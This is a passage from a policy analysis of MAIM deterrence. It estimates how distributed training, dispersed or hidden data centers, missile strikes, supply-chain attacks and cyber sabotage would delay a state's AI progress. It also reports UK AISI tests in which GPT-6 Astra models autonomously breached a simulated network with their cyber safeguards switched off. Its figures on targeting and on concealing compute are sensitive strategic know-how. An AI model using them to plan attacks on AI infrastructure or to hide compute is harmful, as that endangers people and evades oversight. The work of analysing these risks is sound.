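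A state would still lose efficiency by averaging many separate copies of the model. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight had the same effect as reducing compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend suggests a factor of about 1.8 for 20 sites and 6 for 10,000. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a more encouraging result. With eight learners, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed as well as conventionally trained ones. Yet one of its largest comparisons, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used over 10,000 times less compute than Grok 4. The paper also finds that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. If that continues, the older estimates of lost efficiency are too pessimistic, but no one has published a test near frontier scale.

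### Reinforcement learning and AI researchers

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pretraining is the hardest kind of work to spread across sites, and it is a shrinking part of what frontier developers do.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and the chips that do it don't need to communicate with each other. They need a fairly recent copy of the model and send back text. Epoch AI notes that the copy can be two to five updates out of date. Sending a trillion-parameter model to a distant site over a 10-gigabit link would take 27 minutes, which is tolerable if the site then works for several hours. INTELLECT-2, the largest scattered run of this kind as of late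 2025, combined attempts from more than 800 machines or clusters, which together used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the weights. But the remaining fifth of the compute went to ordinary training, and the same company ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

Running finished models as AI researchers is easier still. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill 25 chips that each have 80 gigabytes of memory. If each copy used 40 chips, to leave room for the work itself, and each chip drew about 1.5 kilowatts, a 10-megawatt site could run about 165 copies. Each copy can serve many AI researchers at once. The researchers would exchange ideas, code and results, which need very little bandwidth.

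This is awkward for MAIM, whose proponents most want to deter intelligence recursion. But AI researchers also need to run experiments. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, points out that bigger data centers let laboratories run more and larger experiments. Small experiments can be spread across sites as easily as the researchers can. Large experiments, like building each new generation of model, are training runs and face all the difficulties described above. Scattered sites could sustain much of the recursion if it advances mainly through clever ideas that take little compute to test. If it depends on ever larger training runs, they could not sustain it for long without a way to combine their compute.

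### Can small sites stay hidden?

Scattered sites would be much harder to attack if they were also secret. Wildeford and Delaney worried that advances in distributed computing might let AI projects develop in relative secrecy, without the large data centers that rivals can see today.

Large sites are easy to spot because they need substations, rows of cooling equipment and many months of construction. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The other 56% is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI is still expanding its coverage and intelligence agencies can also use informants and intercepted messages. Connecting large sites with dedicated fiber doesn't hide them, and laying the fiber creates more permits and construction to notice.

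The clues weaken as sites shrink, some faster than others. A 10-megawatt site gives off a hundredth of the heat of a gigawatt campus and uses about as much power as a factory. An observer might well detect it without being able to tell that it trains AI. Its construction is also less distinctive, although building a hundred such sites gives observers more chances to notice one.

Spreading compute across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a state has to buy. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of compute takes about 370,000 chips, in racks that cost $15 billion. Buying that many leaves traces with manufacturers, shippers and banks, unless the state makes its own chips and keeps the records to itself. A large number of unexplained chips may be enough evidence for someone enforcing a treaty, but an attacker also needs to know where they went.

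Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that small scattered sites could train large models, though much less efficiently, and that the purchases and staff they require would help reveal them. A modest reserve of compute would be easier to hide than a whole frontier project. A state might also forgo secrecy and spread the work among data centers that already serve ordinary customers. Rivals would know about many of these sites but might not know which ones were doing the work.

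### Falling compute needs

AI systems of any given ability become easier to scatter across sites over time. Lee estimated in December 2025 that the largest data center could complete 23 training runs on the scale of GPT-4 in a month, or about 70 in the time GPT-4's own training took. At that pace, one run would need about a seventieth of the site's capacity. If the site drew 500 megawatts, the run would need about 7 megawatts, which a small data center could supply.

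That gain comes from bigger sites and better chips. Better algorithms add to it by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut that compute to a third each year, an assumption close to published estimates for pretraining, a run that needs a gigawatt today would need 333 megawatts in a year and 37 megawatts in three years, even if chips didn't improve.

However, the frontier is also advancing. At the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI reported, the largest runs three years from now would use 125 times as much compute as today's. A state confined to small sites could reproduce today's best model after its rivals had moved far beyond it. Efficient algorithms help the owners of large sites at least as much, because they can use the same methods on more chips.

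The importance of falling compute needs depends on what rivals fear. Supporters of MAIM mostly fear a wide gap in AI ability, and small sites can do little to create one as long as other countries keep training on large ones. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to start a runaway recursion, falling compute needs will eventually bring that level within reach of sites too small to find. Threats against data centers would then stop working, even if large campuses remained vulnerable.

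### The price of scattering in a race

The older DiLoCo results suggest that a run that would take 100 days at a single site would take about 180 days on 20 sites with the same total compute, or about 200 if another 10% were lost to communication. If Google's more recent results held at frontier scale, the same run would take about 110 days. A 100-day delay would use up more than half of a six-month lead, but a 10-day delay would hardly matter.

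Companies have little reason to accept even the smaller delay. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering and more things that can break. Once they need around 10 gigawatts, it expects them to link sites ranging from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Li and colleagues report that limits on power are already forcing Meta to spread future training across several regions. This dispersal produces more sites, but all of them are large and easy to see. A government that wanted its compute in much smaller pieces would probably have to pay for that itself.

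A country might not need to train across scattered sites in peacetime. A 100-day delay is a serious handicap for a leader whose rivals train normally, but it is better than stopping for a country that has just lost its main campuses. It makes sense for a country at risk of such a loss to train at large sites while it can and keep the fiber, software and saved models ready to continue elsewhere. It has to prepare in advance because engineers can't easily adapt a frontier run to a new training method in the middle of a crisis. Delaney therefore lists early investment in distributed training among the policies for a government that would rather race than accept MAIM.

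## How many sites would an attacker have to destroy, and how long would the delay last?

A country can resume using any chips that survive an attack, so the number of sites matters as much as the protection at each one. The United States has by far the most compute to lose. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone there, compared with about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

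### Where the compute is

In early December 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers, most of them American, that could together supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computers. The five largest, all in the United States, accounted for 4.4 gigawatts, or 28%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. At the 46% estimate, the five largest would hold roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

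The biggest campuses seem to be gaining share. A year earlier, by Epoch AI's count, 13 large American sites held only about 15% of the world total. The record for compute at a single site has been doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth in overall compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI misses many data centers under 100 megawatts and warns that together they could hold a lot of compute.

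Scaling up from the tracked sites suggests a world total of about 34 gigawatts, with an American share of about 25. This estimate is crude because older chips do less computing per watt.

Estimates of China's compute depend on what one counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino used the country's AI workloads to estimate that it needs the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. His colleague Aqib Zakaria had earlier reached 2.7 million by counting the chips that Chinese firms bought, smuggled, made or rented. The five largest American sites together have the equivalent of 4.9 million H100s.

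Much less is public about where the Chinese chips are. Only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's September list were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. One Huawei data center that Epoch AI studied has about 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, 7% as much as the world's largest site. China's compute would fill 27 data centers the size of Huawei's. Some of that compute is outside China, because Zakaria's count includes capacity rented from Western cloud companies. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that an attacker might have to strike data centers in neutral states to cut off an enemy's cloud computing.

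### What the strike model found

The 2026 study *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* goes furthest in estimating what an attacker would gain. Its author took comments from Khoja, who defends MAIM, and from MIRI's Abecassis, who has criticized it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a target, such as the effective compute needed to train a superintelligence.
2. Forecast each country's compute. A forecast by Romeo Dean supplies the world total, and Epoch AI's databases supply most of the information on national shares and the sizes of sites.
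3. Forecast how fast algorithms will improve, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, more compute for experiments means faster improvement.
4. Remove the compute that an attack would destroy, rerun the forecast and see how much later the country reaches the target.

Effective compute is the amount of computing the chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it doubles if a new algorithm needs half as many operations for the same result. The author started with China's share of world compute at 14%, based on the ChinaTalk estimates, and lowered it to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming the United States would have restricted some imports, smuggling and remote access.

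The study groups its attacks into minimal, medium and maximal strikes. There are two kinds of minimal strike:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers | 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain | Leading chip and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centers and supply chain together | Not much more peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
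| Maximal | As above, plus 90% of new compute every month | Much the largest slowdown |

Supply-chain strikes are effective in the model because most of the relevant compute has yet to be made. Fewer than a dozen plants make and package the most advanced chips, and the author expects that losing them would remove more than 90% of new compute for years. But these strikes achieve less as a country installs the chips it needs, and much of the opportunity has gone by the time powerful AI systems give rivals clear evidence of danger. A Chinese attack on this supply would also hurt China, which relies heavily on Nvidia chips that it imports or smuggles.

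The author suggests treating a physical attack as a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years in every scenario. The attacker would need to hit several dozen data centers and chip plants in total, a count the author calls conservative.

The three-year limit depends heavily on how fast software is expected to improve. In the model, AI systems do more and more of the research, so algorithms improve too quickly for a chip shortage to hold a country back indefinitely. Someone who expects slower progress should expect the same attack to cause a longer delay, but should also see less reason to attack, because a rival's lead is so frightening mainly when research is fast and automated.

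### Why one attack wears off

Some simple arithmetic shows why destroying most of a country's compute achieves so little in the model. Suppose a country's compute triples every year, and set the stock on the day of the attack at 1. Without an attack, the stock after t years would be 3ᵗ. If the attacker destroys 90% of the stock once and all planned additions continue, the country has

3ᵗ − 0.9.

The stock is back to 1 when 3ᵗ reaches 1.9, which takes about seven months. After a year, the stock is 2.1 instead of 3. The country would otherwise have reached 2.1 after about eight months, so it is four months behind. After two years, it is about five weeks behind.

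This attack could also postpone any milestone that depended only on the stock of chips by at most seven months. The delay would be seven months for a country on the verge of the milestone and three months for a country a year away. Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances required an attack to set American AI back by at least six months, so even a strike this destructive would barely qualify, and only if it came just before the United States reached the milestone.

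Tripling each year is slightly faster than recent growth, and slower growth makes the damage last longer. At 2.6-fold a year, the old level returns in eight months and the lag after a year is five months. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though this is not statistically significant.

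Things look very different if the attacker can also prevent 90% of the additions. The stock is then 0.1 × 3ᵗ, always a tenth of what it would have been, and the lag stays at

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

Destroying the chip plants as well would create what the study calls a double filter. If losing the plants cut deliveries by 90% and strikes destroyed 90% of what arrived, only 1% of the planned additions would survive, and the lag would rise toward 4.2 years.

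The lag depends on the fraction of compute that survives. Destroying half of the stock puts the country about eight months behind at first, destroying 90% puts it 25 months behind, and destroying 99% puts it 50 months behind. Going from 90% to 99% adds as much initial delay as the first 90% did, although it removes only a tenth as much compute. That extra delay would be harder for an attacker to achieve, because the last tenth of the compute is likely to be in the smallest and least visible sites.

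All these lags are in chips, and lags in AI ability would be shorter. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and a permanent loss of 90% of the chips would delay AI progress by only about one year. This estimate is too low, because researchers with fewer chips would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements. The study's software model is meant to account for this.

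### Would anyone keep building?

The seven-month recovery assumes that construction goes ahead as if nothing had happened. The study's author concedes that attacks would scare off private investors and insurers, and says the results describe a government that has decided to race through the sabotage and pay whatever it takes to stay on schedule. If less gets built, recovery takes longer. The following table again assumes a country whose compute was tripling each year and that loses 90% of it:

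| Share of planned additions completed | Time to regain the old level | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 months | 4 months |
| Half | 11 months | 11 months |
| A fifth | 19 months | 20 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 25 months |
| None | Never | 37 months |

An investment collapse could therefore help the attacker more than the physical damage. It could come quickly, because the industry increasingly depends on outside money. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders may not want to finance the replacement of a $40 billion campus during a missile campaign.

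A government could pay to rebuild. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, a share that a frightened government could afford. Rebuilding 90% of the estimated 25 gigawatts of American AI capacity would cost more, about $850 billion at Epoch AI's latest figure of $38 billion per gigawatt (down from $44 billion when it launched its database). Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

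Money would not remove every delay, because large campuses open in stages and many of the planned additions would have gone into new halls on the sites the attacker had just hit. The chips for those halls might arrive on time but have no power or cooling. New sites take up to two years to build, though a government might waive permits and use half-empty commercial buildings in the meantime.

There is little direct evidence about how investors would behave. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the buildout. Sustained attacks on American or Chinese territory would be a far bigger shock. Completing all the planned additions is probably the best case for the defender. Completing between a fifth and a half of them seems more plausible for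 the first year, with a recovery after that if the state takes over the financing. On those figures, a year after a single attack that destroyed 90% of American compute, the country would be roughly one to two years behind.

China would find it harder to rebuild than the United States would. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says that with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and the United States would presumably try to cut off both legal and illegal imports during a conflict. If China's compute were growing by 50% a year (an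 invented rate), China would need 19 months to recover from a single 90% loss, even if it completed every planned addition on schedule.

The study describes an American attack on China as difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States as almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more sites, farther from home, and would probably suffer a counterstrike on its own smaller stock of compute, which it could not easily replace.

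### Giving the surviving chips to one laboratory

A government can also recover by reassigning the compute it has left. In the strike model, giving the leading laboratory nine-tenths of the surviving compute for research, and nine-tenths of everything built later, nearly cancels out a medium strike. After a lighter attack, the laboratory can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The author calls such attacks "involuntary industrial policy" and gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms Washington into taking over the industry.

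Public figures from the end of 2025 make this result less surprising than it sounds. The world then had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, and 72% of that is 10.8 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, probably the largest user among the leading laboratories, had about 1.74 million and divided them roughly evenly between research and serving customers. An attack that destroyed 90% of American compute would have gone like this:

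- Before the attack, the leading laboratory used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research.
- The attack left 1.08 million in the whole country.
- The government gave nine-tenths of those, about 970,000, to the laboratory.

The laboratory would have had slightly more compute for research after the attack than before it. If it had been using only 37% of its compute to serve customers, as the study assumes, it would have lost about a tenth of its research compute.

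This assumption favors the defender. Every other laboratory in the country would have to stop work, along with the services that customers and businesses use. Google and Amazon design their own chips, while Meta and Microsoft mostly use Nvidia's, so engineers would need time to adapt the laboratory's software to all the kinds that survived. Many of the surviving chips would be at small, scattered sites, which are better suited to running AI researchers than to training one large model. In the model of the attack, the government nevertheless completes the transfer in the same month.

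A government takeover might be easier to organize than it sounds, since five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their chips are spread over many sites, but the government would have few owners to deal with.

This maneuver will probably become less effective. In 2025 the leading laboratory used only about a sixth of American compute, so the government could have requisitioned much more for it. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share of world compute within a few years. If one of them already had half of the country's compute and devoted 90% of it to research, an attacker who destroyed more than half of the country's compute would leave the laboratory worse off, even if the government gave it everything that survived. In the 2025 example, the attacker would have had to destroy more than 91%. Centralization is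 therefore a strong defense today but may be weaker in the last year before superintelligence, when an attack is most likely.

### Dozens of targets or hundreds?

Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND. Mazarr has since restated the objection, writing that neither country can hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The strike model's figure of several dozen targets is closer to his than it looks.

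One difference is what each source counts. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers. The strike model also counts sites, each of which may contain several targets, so 40 sites with five targets each would make 200 targets. Mazarr does not list what he means by "AI-related", which could include power stations, laboratories and offices as well as data centers.

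The amount of compute an attacker wants to destroy matters even more. American compute totals roughly 25 gigawatts, so half is about 12 gigawatts. The five largest sites supply 4.4 gigawatts, and the other 94 tracked sites average about 120 megawatts each. An attacker would therefore have to destroy dozens of sites to reach 12 gigawatts. Beyond the top five, it would take about 65 more if the rest were all the same size, and fewer if the attacker started with the biggest.

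Destroying 90% would mean disabling about 22 gigawatts. Even if all 99 sites tracked by Epoch AI were American, they would account for only 15.7 gigawatts. The attacker would have to disable another 6.4 gigawatts at data centers that Epoch has not yet catalogued. If those averaged 50 megawatts each, the attacker would have to destroy almost 130 of them, for a total of about 230 sites.

The number of sites an attacker would have to destroy is very uncertain because it depends on how much of the world's compute the tracked sites hold. It would be fewer than 99 if they hold 79%, the top of Epoch AI's range, and more than 450 if they hold 30%. Intelligence agencies presumably know of sites that Epoch AI does not, so they may be less uncertain. The central estimate suggests that an attacker would have to destroy dozens of sites to eliminate half of American compute and hundreds to eliminate nearly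 all of it.

Mazarr's number is therefore reasonable for an attack meant to stop the United States, and the model's for one meant to slow it down. The model's count is also based on the assumption that companies will keep putting most new chips into a few giant campuses, which would reduce the number of sites an attacker needed to destroy. A government that deliberately dispersed its compute would raise the number again. China has perhaps a tenth of the compute, but its sites are smaller, so destroying a few dozen may be enough to stop or slow it, if the attacker knows where they all are.

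### What dispersal does to the odds

More sites also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any given site, that the outcomes are independent, and that all the sites are the same size. The chance of destroying all of n sites is 0.9ⁿ, which falls quickly. The chance of destroying at least 80% of them hardly changes:

| Number of sites | Chance of destroying all | Chance of destroying at least 80% |
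|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 30 | 4% | 97% |

Dispersal thus makes total destruction very unlikely, but the attacker still destroys 90% of the compute on average, however many sites there are. An attacker can be more confident of doing serious damage with 30 sites than with five, because a single surviving site holds a thirtieth of the compute rather than a fifth.

Dispersal therefore does little for a company that wants to keep its full computing capacity, but much more for a government that needs only a small fraction of it. With 30 sites, an average of three would survive, and the 2025 example suggests that a tenth of the country's computing capacity could keep the leading laboratory's research going at close to its old pace.

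The 4% figure assumes that the outcome at each site is independent of the others. But if the attacker has misjudged a type of defense, it will probably fail at every site that uses it, and if its intelligence and weapons are as good as it hopes, it may succeed almost everywhere. Linked outcomes make both complete success and widespread failure more likely, so the true chance of destroying all 30 sites could be well above 4%. However, if there is a site the attacker doesn't know about, the chance of complete success falls to zero.

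An attacker can improve the odds by attacking each site twice. If the second attempt also has a 90% chance of success, regardless of why the first one failed, each site has a 1% chance of surviving, and the chance of destroying all 30 rises from 4% to 74%. This requires planning 60 attacks instead of 30, and separate halls, interceptors or sites rebuilt afterward could require more.

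## Could cyberattacks and covert sabotage do the job instead?

Hendrycks and his co-authors call missile strikes on data centers "likely unnecessary" because quieter sabotage could disable an AI project at lower risk. If they are right, burying and dispersing compute protects it much less than one would expect from the engineering. Burial does not stop malicious code, and an attacker who compromises software shared by many sites does not need to locate each one.

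### The case for quiet sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands would not need new orders, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct.

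Sabotage also gives the victim a milder way to respond. A reader commenting under Delaney's essay suggests that a government under pressure to retaliate could sabotage the other side's AI projects without widening the conflict.

Delaney adds that an attacker could secretly tamper with a model, or just claim to have done so, and that extra chips and sites would do nothing to prevent either. A government that couldn't rule out tampering might not dare to use the model in its armed forces, where a lead in AI would matter most.

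But covert sabotage is a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to signal a rival's growing alarm, but a developer that blames a failed training run on its own bug loses time without learning that anyone is alarmed. The attacker also can't easily prove that it has access, because proof would help the victim shut it out.

### Saved copies and the Stuxnet precedent

David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they should notice interference well before the run ends. They can then resume from a copy saved before the damage.

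How much this delays the developer depends on how often the attacker gets back in. As an invented example, suppose a run goes well for 30 days between intrusions, and the developer takes 5 days to notice each one and another 5 to clean up. A 100-day run then suffers three interruptions and takes 130 days. To halve the developer's speed, the attacker would need a new intrusion after every 10 good days, while the developer is watching for one. If the damage is too subtle to notice until the end of the run, the developer could lose all 100 days.

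Destroying hardware would have a more lasting effect. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, which fits the common outside estimate of about 1,000 out of roughly 9,000. Those centrifuges were nearly identical and had a single operator, whereas AI chips come in several designs and belong to different companies. Abecassis expects someone would spot an attack and contain it, if only by turning off the power, before it reached most of the chips.

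An 11% loss of compute would hardly matter to a country whose stock triples every year, because it would set the country back less than six weeks. To cause even an initial delay of six months, the attacker would have to destroy 42% of the country's compute at once.

Stuxnet is only one case, though, and its makers wanted it to stay hidden, which limited how much it could break. An attacker that didn't care about hiding might do far more damage. AI hardware is also less varied than one might expect from the number of sites. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and each presumably manages many of its sites with the same software.

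### Games in which nobody stopped

MIRI also offers some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The projects slowed on both sides but continued. Abecassis had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

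He calls this "a limited sample", and it is very weak evidence about what sabotage can do, because he doesn't say how many games there were and their outcomes depend on what the players and organizers already believe about sabotage. The games are better evidence of what people choose when sabotage is an option, and the players apparently found low-level sabotage easy to start and easy to tolerate.

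Slowing both sides equally would not remove the leader's advantage. If sabotage cuts both countries to three-quarters speed, the follower needs eight months to do catch-up work that would have taken six. Sabotaging only the leader could matter more, because two years at three-quarters speed would set it back six months, the delay Delaney requires to count the attacks as a success.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because protecting its projects slows it down whether or not anyone attacks. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a policy, but it gives up much of the original claim, because a state that expects a delay has much less reason to stay out of the race than one that expects to fail.

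### Does dispersal help against hackers?

Dispersing compute makes it harder to disable by cyberattack but can make the models easier to steal. When sites train one model by splitting the data between them, each usually holds a complete copy, so a thief only needs to get into one. If an intruder has a 5% chance at each site and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is 40% with 10 sites and 79% with 30, while the chance of getting into half of the 30 is practically zero.

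That protection depends on the sites being different. Thirty sites in thirty towns may share a flaw if they have the same hardware, software and administrators. Variety among operators helps more than distance does. A government would lose some of that variety if it gave all the surviving chips to one laboratory after an attack, because the laboratory would want to run its own software everywhere.

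More sites also mean more links between them, and more technicians and contractors whom a rival could recruit. When sites train a model jointly, each site's updates feed into the shared model, so tampering at one site can affect all of them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organizations to reduce what they expose to the internet. A state with its own fiber network could follow that advice across dozens of sites, but a project that trains over the public internet could not.

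### AI-driven attack and defense in 2026

Abecassis wrote in April 2025, when AI was much worse at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete unaided would take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months.

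In April 2026 the institute reported that a model had, for the first time, completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, covers a much harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help:

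| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models worked somewhat like human security researchers, testing their own guesses about the network and making or fixing tools when they needed them. According to the institute, this was new in its simulations.

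The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A state with its own model can do the same, so the result is more relevant to states than to ordinary users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had earlier said that its simulations generally do not penalize a model for setting off alerts. At a well-defended laboratory, an intruder that sets off an alarm may lose its access before it can use it.

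The target was also an ordinary business network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could find and exploit a path through it, not whether they could disable a large training cluster or keep it disabled while its owner worked to restore it. The result makes it more likely that an attacker could get into an AI laboratory, but it has little bearing on Abecassis's objections, which mostly concern what happens after the attacker is inside.

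Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a separate test on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest of the four levels, which is probably the most similar to a laboratory that has prepared for attacks by a hostile state.

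Defenders are using AI too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Faster patching makes sabotage prepared in advance less reliable, because an agency that gained access through a hidden flaw years ago could lose that access in a routine update just before needing it.

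British officials still expect AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported a September warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an automated fix can break the defender's own systems, a risk that doesn't deter attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the agency was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none exploited new kinds of weakness. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that the risk has changed for all organizations.

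A leading AI laboratory may be better able to defend itself than most organizations, because it has the strongest models and can use them to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else gets them. A country that is behind in AI has the most reason to sabotage the leader but would usually have to use weaker models. The leader's advantage could be small. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, models whose weights anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and the gap has since narrowed. A country could also steal the leader's model and use it against the leader.

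### What if the computers become too secure?

A government could prevent much of this cyberattack and sabotage if it accepted the inconvenience. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is already enough to build data centers that protect finished models from the most capable states. The design uses strict partitions, one-way data links, and components that engineers have mathematically proved correct. It also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry.

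Those rules suit a site that runs a finished model. They would hamper a research project, which changes its code constantly, and would probably hamper an intelligence recursion most. The design is meant to prevent theft and tampering, so it might not keep a site running if someone sabotaged its power supply.

Success would create a different problem. A rival that can no longer hack a project has lost the mildest steps on the escalation ladder, and if it is frightened enough, it may turn to physical attack. Suppose it always tries cyberattacks first and, if they fail, goes on to missiles one time in five. (The commenter under Delaney's essay guessed 20% for direct strikes by China.) Better security might change the outcome like this:

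| Chance that cyberattacks work | Chance of missile strikes | Chance that the rival gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 72% |

In this example, better security more than doubles the risk of missile strikes, but the most likely outcome is that the rival stops trying to interfere. The commenter expects roughly the same, saying that if security becomes too good, China would be reluctant to escalate and would speed up its own AI project. MAIM would then have failed without a war, and the race would be faster.

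Delaney suggests that a government stop short of the highest security level to reduce the risk of missile strikes, but only if it prefers MAIM to an American race to superintelligence. This would leave the country's most valuable models exposed to theft. Delaney sees some benefit in that, because a rival that can keep stealing the leader's models may never fall far enough behind to feel it has to attack, though it might lack the chips to make full use of them. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise worry that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models. But a thief can also copy, alter and run a stolen model without the original developer's safeguards.

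Hendrycks and his co-authors want security that stops terrorists but not the most capable states. That requires a wide gap between what the two can do, and AI is narrowing it. The NCSC attributes much of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models. If a small group can soon buy the skills of a state agency for a few hundred dollars a run, a laboratory left vulnerable to foreign intelligence services will be vulnerable to that group too.

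## What have strikes on nuclear programs and data centers shown?

No one is publicly known to have attacked a rival's frontier AI project. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs and, since March 2026, on ordinary data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja made the comparison with Iran in September 2025, three months after American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites. A second war with Iran has since made the comparison easier to test.

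In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counted only three targeted attacks: on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. This small sample is also skewed, because it excludes cases where a threat worked and no strike followed. It is therefore evidence about what happens after deterrence fails, but only weak evidence about how often deterrence succeeds.

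### Iraq's Osirak reactor

Osirak was a research reactor that France supplied to Iraq, above ground and subject to international inspection. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter recounts that before the airstrike, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core at a French plant in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers who worked for the program.

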